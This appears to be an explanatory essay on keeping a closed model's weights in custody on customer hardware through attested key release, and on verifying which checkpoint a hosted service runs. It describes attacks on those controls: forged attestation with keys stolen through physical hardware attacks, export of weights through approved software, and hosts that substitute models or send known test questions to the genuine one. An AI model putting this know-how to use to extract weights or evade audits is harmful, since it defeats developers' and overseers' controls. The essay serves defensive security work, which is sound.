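Suppose the customer has one approved machine and one ordinary machine. The ordinary machine could request a challenge, forward it to the approved machine and send back the resulting evidence as its own. The evidence would be genuine and fresh. But it would contain the approved machine's public key, so the ordinary machine would receive a sealed key that it couldn't open.

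| What a dishonest customer might try | What should stop it |
|---|---|
| Reusing evidence from an earlier launch | The single-use challenge |
| Forwarding another machine's evidence | Sealing the key to the machine that produced the evidence |
| Changing the serving program | The list of accepted measurements |
| Writing a looser policy and signing it | The broker accepts only a manifest chosen in advance |

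The last defence is needed because anyone can sign a manifest. If a broker accepted any policy that came with a request, as long as the signatures were valid, customers could set their own conditions.

The broker's operator must also be trustworthy. If the hospital ran the broker on an ordinary server, the hospital could take Z's key and ignore the policy. The lab would therefore want to run the broker itself or have a third party run it.

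### An accepted launch and a refused one

Siddique ran WCM's public example for the Agentic AI Foundation article. The program created a manifest, signed it as both builder and custodian, checked the signatures and set the broker to use it. The broker released the key for a request with the approved measurement. It refused a second request, which had a new challenge and the measurement of a modified serving program, with the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements".

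For Z, a hospital engineer might make the second launch after adding a few lines of code that save the decrypted weights to disk. The measurement would no longer be 5e1c..., and the hospital wouldn't be able to open the encrypted file.

An engineer who installed an urgent security patch would get the same refusal, because the broker can't distinguish a patch from an attack. The lab and the custodian would first have to approve the new measurement, and eventually remove the old one so that the customer couldn't return to the flawed version. They could have to do this regularly. Fortanix, a security company, already sells a service that attests AI workloads and releases keys to them, and Spectro Cloud offers to keep customers' GPU hosts in the state that attestation depends on.

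### Renewal and withdrawal

Refusing future launches won't stop a serving program that already has the key. WCM therefore requires the program to renew its authorisation at set intervals, and to stop serving and wipe the key if it fails to renew in time.

Shorter authorisations let the lab stop the model sooner but make the hospital more vulnerable to faults at the broker. Suppose each authorisation lasts 24 hours and the program tries to renew it every 12. If the lab withdraws permission just after a renewal, the hospital can keep using Z for another 24 hours. If the broker breaks down just before a renewal, the hospital has 12 hours before its model stops. With a one-hour authorisation, the lab could stop the model within an hour, but a half-hour fault at the broker might interrupt patient care.

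The lab depends on the approved software on the customer's machine to do the stopping and wiping. The software also needs a clock that the customer can't set back. Das describes an attack on a different kind of limit, in which someone restores an old snapshot of a virtual machine and so erases the software's record of what it has already used up. A renewal system that kept its records in ordinary storage could have the same weakness.

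Wiping the key isn't enough either, because by then the program has copied the decrypted weights into GPU memory, where they work without the key. A safe implementation has to erase the weights too. Siddique acknowledges that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that a real deployment has erased its memory.

WCM can withdraw permission to use a protected copy, but it can't retrieve a copy that has already escaped.

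### Signatures, derivatives and open weights

An OMS signature identifies a release and its signer, while a WCM manifest gives the conditions for decrypting it. WCM can optionally link the signed release to the weights named in the manifest.

The link is useful because encryption changes the digest. The hospital can confirm that its encrypted file arrived intact, but it can't hash the decrypted weights and compare the result with the lab's signed list. The serving program could do that inside the trusted execution environment after decrypting the weights.

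Derivatives are a bigger problem for custody. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes Z on its own records inside the protected environment. The new model's weights will be close to Z's, so if the program saves them unencrypted, the hospital effectively has Z. The same applies to a quantized copy. The program would have to encrypt every derivative before it left the environment, with an unlocking policy at least as strict as Z's. WCM's test suite includes cases on the lineage of derivatives, so OPAQUE has evidently considered it, but a correct record of lineage wouldn't help the lab if the program had already saved the weights unencrypted.

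A lock is pointless for open model A because the hospital can download an unencrypted copy, but it could still protect a private derivative. Pogorelec writes that enterprises are fine-tuning open models on their own data. A company that had kept model B private could use WCM to run it on a partner's servers. WCM would then protect only what the fine-tuning added, since the partner can get A for free.

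### The evidence for WCM

WCM's test suite has 91 cases at four levels: 32 at the first, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. The cases cover signatures, key release, custody while the model is running, and lineage. The reference software passes all of them.

The tests check the protocol's logic using synthetic evidence and invented root certificates, and they skip the cryptographic checks for GPUs. The public demonstration runs the broker and the customer's program in one ordinary Python process, with a placeholder for the real key. All 91 tests could therefore pass despite a bug in the GPU evidence check, which is essential for large models. Siddique calls the run a self-test, not an independent certification.

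OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware. According to Pogorelec, it used an NVIDIA H100 and separate AMD and Intel servers hosted on Microsoft's and Google's clouds. These runs are better evidence because they suggest that the protocol works with real chips. But a single H100 has far too little memory for Z, and a server in Microsoft's or Google's cloud is easier to protect than one in the customer's own building, where the customer can open the machine.

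OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of the software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. A measurement depends on exact bytes, so if the hospital can compile the published code and get the same measurement as the lab, it can confirm which program it is being asked to run. However, the two builds came from the same code and would share any mistake in it.

WCM is still one vendor's proposal, with seemingly no independent implementation yet and little outside criticism beyond Pogorelec's article. OPAQUE has contributed a related format to the Linux Foundation, TRACE, which records what ran and under which policies. Siddique said at the time that runtime evidence works as a standard only if it is "not controlled by the vendor producing it". By that reasoning OPAQUE should also contribute WCM, but it does not appear to have done so.

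### Attacks on the hardware

Everything so far depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections around such keys or the data next to them:

| Attack | Year | Result | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp | 2023 | Defeated SEV-SNP's protection against tampering | None, because it used only software |
| HyperTheft | 2024 | Extracted model weights | Not reported |
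| WireTap and Battering RAM | 2025 | Compromised servers with an older type of memory | $50 to $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Took keys from Intel's and AMD's newer systems | Under $1,000 |

The first two entries come from Unmitigated Risk, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives the costs for WireTap and Battering RAM.

TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, is the most serious attack for WCM. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying they extracted "secret attestation keys from fully updated machines in trusted status". They also used keys stolen from CPUs to undermine NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. SecurityWeek explains that an attacker could then run AI workloads without the hardware protections.

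If the hospital extracted the key from one of its own servers, it could sign a report falsely stating that the approved program was running there. The report would contain the right measurement and a fresh challenge, so the broker would seal Z's key to a program the hospital chose. As Pogorelec points out, a valid signature doesn't show whether the key used to make it was authorised or stolen. The hospital would need to succeed only once because it already has the encrypted weights.

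According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and takes about three minutes once the equipment is in place. A customer who runs Z in its own building already has both. Earlier work had put the price of suitable equipment at around $170,000. The equipment now costs under $1,000, which is within the budget RAND assigns to the weakest attackers on its scale, though the attack still takes skill.

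The earlier attacks affected Intel's third-generation Xeon chips, and TEE.fail extended them to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6, according to Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025). Intel and AMD regard physical attacks as outside the scope of these products. Keysight says this has always been true of confidential computing in general.

That position is reasonable when a customer rents a server from a large cloud company, because guards keep outsiders away from the machines. It is much less reassuring for WCM, which is meant to protect the weights from the people who have the machines. A maker can often fix a software flaw with an update, and the broker can then refuse older versions. In February 2025, for example, Google disclosed a flaw that let someone load malicious low-level code onto AMD processors. Physical weaknesses are harder to fix in chips that customers already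 own.

The broker can reject a stolen key once someone has revoked it, but the lab may never find out about the theft. A safer policy would accept only named machines in a building run by someone the lab trusts. The lab would then rely on that operator's guards as well as the hardware, and the customer would lose part of what it wanted.

The number of customers matters too. If each had a 2% chance of extracting the weights, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one of 50 customers would succeed is

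1 − 0.98^50 = 64%

A single success could make Z an open model. The 2% is invented, but the lab should consider all its customers together before approving another.

### Approved software that exports weights

A dishonest customer may not need to attack the chip if they can get the approved program to export the weights. Siddique writes that "an attested application with an approved export function still has that function." The function may be there for good reasons, such as saving checkpoints after fine-tuning or writing memory to disk after a crash.

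Files that the program loads after launch are another risk. Suppose the approved program lets the hospital add its own adapters and accepts them as pickle files. Code hidden in an adapter would then run inside the protected environment with access to Z, and the measurement taken at launch wouldn't change. The lab should require safetensors for such files and remove every feature the customer doesn't need.

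Das lists other ways data can leave, including through shared memory, debugging tools, diagnostic reports and the links between processors and GPUs. Controlling one of these routes achieves little if the same data can leave through another.

The lab also can't limit outgoing traffic on the hospital's network. At 10 gigabits per second, someone could copy all of Z out in 27 minutes, or the 4-bit version in seven.

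The customer can also distil Z by training another model on its answers. Das accepts that his proposal wouldn't stop someone from doing this with answers they were allowed to receive. When Z runs as a service, the lab can at least look for suspicious patterns of requests. A customer who wants Z on its own hardware usually wants to keep its requests private, so the lab would lose that warning.

### A remote off switch

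The customer also has reasons to refuse the arrangement. It would pay for hardware, staff and electricity to run a model that somebody else can turn off. If Z ran in a French hospital with a daily renewal, an export order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could stop it there within a day. This may defeat the purpose for a government that wants its own copy to avoid depending on a foreign company.

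A custodian that both sides trust would help. The contract could let it refuse renewal only for stated reasons, such as non-payment or evidence of tampering, and only after giving notice. But the custodian must obey the law where it operates, so the choice of country may matter as much as the contract.

A site with no internet connection is harder to handle because its machines can't contact an outside broker every day. It would need either a broker on site or authorisations that last for months. An on-site broker would be open to the same physical attacks as the servers, and the lab would have hardly any power to withdraw a long authorisation.

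Customers who find this unacceptable can use an open model. It may be less capable, but nobody can turn it off remotely. The lab's bargaining power therefore depends on how much better Z is than the best open alternative.

### Other ways to release keys

The idea of releasing a key after attestation predates WCM. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have cloud key services that can do it. DigiCert gives the example of an AI vendor whose weights a hospital can decrypt only inside an attested environment, and stresses that attestation controls the key, not the model.

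The usual way to release keys in a data centre offers much less protection from the operator than attested release does. In Kubernetes, a common system for managing programs across many machines, a program requests a secret by presenting an identity, and the service that holds the secrets relies on Kubernetes to confirm that identity. Attested release relies on evidence from the hardware instead, as Confidential AI explains. This matters on a customer's own machines, because the customer controls Kubernetes and could make it confirm any identity.

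WCM adds a policy that travels with the model and is signed by both the builder and the custodian. In principle, the lab could use the same manifest for several clouds and for a customer's own servers, and an auditor could read it. A lab that needs only one cloud is probably safer with an existing cloud service, because it has had more use.

Most confidential AI products protect the customer's data instead of the weights. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes one from the Canadian company Cohere that is meant to hide customers' data from Cohere and the cloud provider. In 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) published a design that aims to protect both users' data and the developer's weights.

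If Z ran at the hospital, the hospital would want to know that the serving program doesn't send scans to the lab, and the lab would want to know that it doesn't give the weights to the hospital. Cohere plans to publish its full serving software so that independent auditors can confirm that it doesn't log, export or leak data. If the lab did the same for the program that runs Z, one review could look for both kinds of leak, and the hospital could compile the code and check that its measurement matches the one in the manifest. But publishing the code would also help anyone looking for a way to extract the weights, and it might reveal techniques that the lab wants to keep secret.

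## Verifying a closed model from outside

Most customers of model Z send prompts to the lab's service or a reseller and get text back, without ever having the model on their own machines. They may want to know whether the service is running Z, and whether it is the same checkpoint that an outside evaluator tested for safety.

Someone who can't hash the files can't use a signed manifest to answer either question. The lab could sign a list of Z's digests and then answer prompts with a cheaper model, and the signature would still be valid. The evaluator may not have the files either. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which an auditor tests a model through an API before release, so she sees its answers but not its files.

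### What a model name refers to

A model name refers to a service made up of weights, hidden instructions, filters, settings, software and hardware, and the provider can change any of these without changing the name. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and then reversed the update, all under the same name. In December 2025, reports that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors led to regulatory action in several jurisdictions. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it is still unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem.

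OpenAI has offered a "system fingerprint" with each answer, which is supposed to identify the configuration behind it more precisely than a model name does. Ristea and Mavroudis sent one prompt with fixed settings 69,600 times across six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and the most common one never made up more than 18.8% of the total. Even dated names, which many researchers treat as fixed versions, had at least 37 fingerprints each.

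This doesn't show that OpenAI changed the weights, because the value may also depend on hardware or serving software. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the value means, and an evaluator can't use it to check whether the model she tested is still being served. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated.

### Committing to a checkpoint

The lab can publish a commitment, which is a hash of Z's digest together with a secret random number, r. This gives the evaluator a fixed value to attach her findings to. To open the commitment, the lab gives an auditor r and lets her hash the files.

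With invented dates, the sequence might go like this:

1. On 4 May the lab enters a commitment to Z, c1, in a public log.
2. The evaluator receives r and hashes the files on the machine that will run her tests. The result fits c1, so she runs the tests and signs a report that cites c1.
3. On 1 June the lab releases Z and signs a statement that the service runs the checkpoint behind c1.
4. On 15 June an auditor picks some of the serving machines, hashes the weights they load, and finds that these fit c1 too.
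5. On 10 July the lab trains Z a little further, keeps the name and logs a new commitment, c2. Anyone can now see that the evaluator's report covers an older checkpoint.

If the evaluator had tested Z only through an API, she could have copied c1 into her report, but she would have had to trust the lab that the checkpoint corresponding to c1 was answering her. Customers must trust the lab in the same way between the auditor's visits. If the lab swapped the weights on 16 June and logged nothing, the log would look correct until somebody inspected the machines again.

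A commitment to the weights also doesn't cover changes to the rest of the service. The lab could rewrite the system prompt, the hidden text placed before the user's own, or loosen a filter that blocks dangerous answers. It could route some requests to a smaller model under the same name. Even an honest lab may serve a quantized copy of Z, which has its own digest, so the auditor would find a mismatch.

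The lab could deal with most of this by committing to each part separately:

```
weights as trained     H(r1, e47b...)
8-bit serving copy     H(r2, 5d90...)
system prompt          H(r3, 1ac6...)
filters                H(r4, b812...)
routing rules          H(r5, 07fe...)
```

Because each line has its own random number, the lab can show an auditor the filters without revealing the system prompt. Changing the prompt also doesn't cast doubt on the weights. Ideally, the evaluator would test the serving copy, because quantization can change behaviour. Otherwise an auditor has to repeat the quantization to confirm that the serving copy came from the weights the evaluator tested.

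None of this connects a particular answer to the committed weights. There are four main ways to do that.

### Comparing answers with a reference copy

The cheapest way is to compare the service's answers with answers from a copy that the tester trusts. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) give the same prompts to both, several times each, and count how often pairs of answers have the same character or token in the same position. In simplified form, their score is

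agreement within the reference + agreement within the service − 2 × agreement between them

Suppose two reference answers agree at 20 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the service agree at 24, and a reference answer and a service answer agree at 18. The score is 20 + 24 − (2 × 18) = 8. If both sets came from the same model with the same settings, all three averages would be about equal and the score would be close to 0.

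With ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it caught a typical altered model about three times in four. But it detects any difference, including harmless ones, and a dishonest host can make detection harder by using an altered model for only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, simulated a host that answered 20% of requests with an 8-bit copy and the rest with the real model. The test flagged this host about as often as it would flag an honest one.

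In one study, classifiers trained to distinguish the text of quantized models from that of the originals were about 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is doesn't work either, because the host can add an instruction to claim another identity. A host can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), the newest test, from TokenRhythm Technologies, is better at detecting diluted substitution. It uses the reference model to score how surprising each answer is. It first adjusts for shifts that affect all the answers, such as an unusual temperature (the setting that controls randomness), then counts the answers that still score more than three standard deviations above what is expected. If the scores followed a normal distribution, an honest host would average about 0.3 such answers in every 200. A host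 that used another model for 10% of requests would return 20 answers from that model in the same sample, and several might exceed the threshold.

On 26 apparently honest services, API-TAIL's false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. With 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the same study, adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' test never detected it. But with ordinary user settings, API-TAIL never detected substitution when the previous Qwen release, as served by Qwen's own developer, generated 10% of the answers. When that model generated 25% of them, API-TAIL detected it 7% of the time.

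### Altered and degraded copies of open models

These tests have been most useful for open models, because anyone with enough hardware can run the reference copy. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers with a different distribution from Meta's published weights. Some differed from the originals as much as an entirely different model would have. (Liang co-founded one of the nine hosts, Together AI, whose services all passed. Anyone can check this, since each audit cost less than a dollar.)

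*Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services running *gpt-oss-120b*. Six ran at 8-bit precision or as "Turbo" versions, and on average they scored 5.5 points lower than the 16-bit services on one mathematics test and 9 points lower on another. The hosts had labelled these versions, so the lower scores are not evidence of deception. But a customer who sees only the name "gpt-oss-120b" in an application wouldn't know which version answered.

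Many hosts that serve a model badly probably do so by mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that some companies hosting Moonshot's Kimi K2 were only 61 to 72% similar to a reference in how they used tools. When Moonshot investigated odd test scores for a later model, it traced a significant share of them to wrong settings for choosing tokens. It also found "widespread" differences between its own service and other hosts', according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Moonshot now publishes a set of tests for hosts, which takes about 15 hours to run on two eight-GPU servers.

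Even the right weights can give bad results. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Kimi K2's published weights in vLLM, a common program for serving models. Moonshot's own service had made 1,286 tool calls without a formatting error, but the first attempt with vLLM was "broken", even though the digests would have matched. Developers' own services can fail in a similar way. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the service from choosing the most likely tokens, so that some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

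### Closed models without a reference copy

An outsider can't run a closed model herself, but she can test a reseller against the lab's official service. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this for "shadow APIs", which resell access to leading models without saying how they get it. They found 17 such services in use in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints, each offering one model, at three of the services, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

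*KBF* (2026) describes a test that uses questions near the edge of a model's knowledge, where models tend to give different answers. It detected all 155 attempted substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons where no model had been substituted. Sixteen comparisons are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%.

The lab could make such tests of resellers unnecessary by signing each answer together with the request. A reseller would then have to pass on the lab's signature, and couldn't produce one for another model's answer.

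Neither method can detect whether the lab itself has replaced Z. If the lab's official service now runs a different model, the reference answers and the reseller's answers will both come from that model, so they will match.

An evaluator can at least test for change over time by saving the model's answers before release, asking the same questions afterwards and comparing the two sets with Gao and colleagues' method. A difference would mean that something had changed, though possibly only the system prompt. A match would be weak evidence that nothing had changed if the lab knew her questions, because a provider can tune a new configuration to give the old answers to the questions it expects, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out.

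### Attested answers

The lab could instead run Z on servers that support remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of the software it is running. *Attestable Audit* (2026) applies this to closed weights. The serving program is open source, while the weights stay secret. The program hashes the weights it loads and includes the digest in the signed report.

The same method can connect an evaluation to the live service. An attested machine loads the weights with digest e47b..., runs a safety test and signs the score. If a live server later reports the same digest, a customer knows that the score applies to the weights on that server, even though nobody has disclosed them. A lab that wants to keep the digest private could probably have both machines report a commitment instead.

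The customer also needs evidence that her answer came from that server and not from another one behind the same address. Sharif's draft proposes giving each deployment its own key to sign the digests of the prompt, the answer and the weights. That works if the key never leaves the attested server. If the lab keeps the key elsewhere, it can sign any model's answers, and the signature becomes what *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) calls "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

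Protection reduces performance modestly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H100 with and without protection. Throughput fell by 15.4% with one request at a time but only 2.9% with 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy service works. They didn't test a model divided among many GPUs.

With attestation, customers have to trust the chip maker and the physical security of the machines. Attacks that extract signing keys from processors are a particular worry because a lab with its own data centre has the physical access it needs to forge reports about itself. A lab that rents servers would need the cloud host's help to do this. Song also notes that this kind of attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium AI chips, so a lab that uses them couldn't cover its whole service.

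### Zero-knowledge proofs of answers

A zero-knowledge proof could show, without revealing the weights, that an answer came from the committed weights. The customer wouldn't have to trust the chip maker or the lab. Until recently, generating these proofs was too slow to be practical. A 2024 system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced each response (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) reports a speed of 110 tokens per second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. That is about 0.009 seconds per token, whereas Xia and colleagues found 0.02 to 0.9 seconds in the systems they compared.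 According to the figures in *Sable* (2026), FlashProve is 54 times as fast as zkLLM per token and active parameter, partly because of better hardware. FlashProve's speed is for texts of 1,024 tokens, and longer texts would take more time per token.

Proving is still expensive compared with just running the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. The lab could reduce the cost by proving only a random sample of answers, chosen after it has sent them. If each proof cost 80 times as much as the answer, proving one answer in 1,000 would add 8% to the cost of the service. If the lab had used another model for 10% of answers, 44 random checks would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them:

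1 − 0.9^44 = 99%

The proof has to cover both how the model computed the probabilities and how the service chose each token. Otherwise the lab could generate an answer with a cheaper model, run that answer through Z and produce a valid proof that Z had processed it.

Song points out that FlashProve and similar systems prove a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while real services use floating-point numbers. The two versions can choose different tokens when the top candidates are nearly tied, and an honest provider then can't prove the answer it gave.

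Song's own design avoids this by checking samples of the real computation, allowing for rounding. It commits to the hidden prompts, number formats and sampling rule as well as the weights, so it covers much more of the service than a digest of Z would. Separate models that filter or summarise the answers need their own commitments.

Under the default guarantee, however, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song argues that real cheating is usually cruder, since switching to a cheaper model makes nearly every sampled step wrong. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, so the design is far from practical for Z.

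Schemes that need less computation prove less. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports a proof in 98.6 milliseconds, but the proof doesn't establish that the whole computation was correct. *Sable* checks every rounding step, but it is not yet zero-knowledge, so its proofs could leak information about closed weights.

### Auditors with access to the weights

An auditor who can run Z inside the lab can repeat customers' requests and compare the answers. The answers usually don't match exactly because of rounding differences. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, the same prompt produced 80 different answers in 1,000 runs, even though the program always picked the most likely token.

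Their method, Token-DiFR, allows for this. A service normally chooses each token by adding random noise to the model's scores and taking the highest total. The noise is generated from a number called a seed, so an auditor who has the seed can recreate it. Suppose Z scores "yes" at 2.0 and "no" at 1.5, and the noise adds 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so Z should output "no". A quantized copy that scored "no" at 1.1 would output "yes" instead, and the auditor would record the gap of 0.3 between Z's two totals. Rounding produces a few small gaps, while a different model produces many more, and larger ones.

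When the provider and auditor both run the right model, over 98% of their tokens match. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly. Small changes in temperature were harder to detect when the provider and auditor used different GPUs.

A model can often read a finished text three to five times as fast as it can write one, so checking one answer in 100 would take roughly 0.2 to 0.3% of the computing power spent on the service. Customers should choose which answers the auditor checks, because the lab could otherwise pick ones it knew were genuine. However, they would have to let the auditor see their prompts.

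*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a less intrusive arrangement in which a trusted auditor has secret verification material and looks only at user-visible summaries of the model's reasoning.

| Method | Access needed | Error rate or overhead | Who or what customers still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | Answers, and a reference copy or service | API-TAIL: up to 6.9% false alarms; caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings | The source of the reference |
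| Attested server | The lab's cooperation and suitable hardware | 2.9 to 15.4% less throughput for a small model | The chip maker and whoever guards the machines |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The lab's cooperation | 70 to 95 times the ordinary computation | The cryptography and the software that implements it |
| Auditor's replay | Weights, prompts, answers and seeds | Almost perfect detection of a 4-bit copy within 300 tokens | The auditor |

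An auditor's replay looks like the most practical choice for Z today, since it needs no special hardware and costs little. Attestation is better for customers who want evidence with every answer. If proofs keep getting faster at close to the recent rate, random proofs could replace much of the auditor's work, but somebody would still have to confirm that the lab had committed to the checkpoint the evaluator tested.

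### Reasons for withholding digests

The identifiers that Ristea and Mavroudis surveyed are dated names, model cards and OpenAI's fingerprint field, and none of them lets a later party verify that the configuration hasn't changed. Ristea and Mavroudis also argue that the EU's AI Act rests on the assumption that an audit stays informative until somebody declares a change. A regulator could make that assumption safer by requiring developers to include a commitment in the documentation they already have to prepare, and an evaluator could refuse to sign a report without one.

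A developer who worries that a published digest would help a thief can publish a commitment instead. Commitments also work for system prompts and filters, which a lab may want to hide from attackers.

A lab might also object that frequent new commitments would let competitors see how often it updates its models. It could obscure the exact timing by publishing one combined commitment every week, whether or not anything had changed. But hiding every change to the weights would defeat the purpose of the commitments, since customers who rely on an evaluation need to know when it no longer applies.

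Serving software changes much more often than weights, and a lab could reasonably object that publishing a new commitment for every small fix would be a burden and would needlessly alarm customers. Separate commitments for the software and the weights would let customers ignore software changes and check only the weights. Computing the digests takes little computation.

Probably the hardest objection to answer, and one a developer wouldn't make in public, is that a dated commitment limits what the developer can later say about which model it was running. Customers and regulators have good reason to ask for such a commitment, because an auditor or a court could use it to prove an undisclosed substitution.
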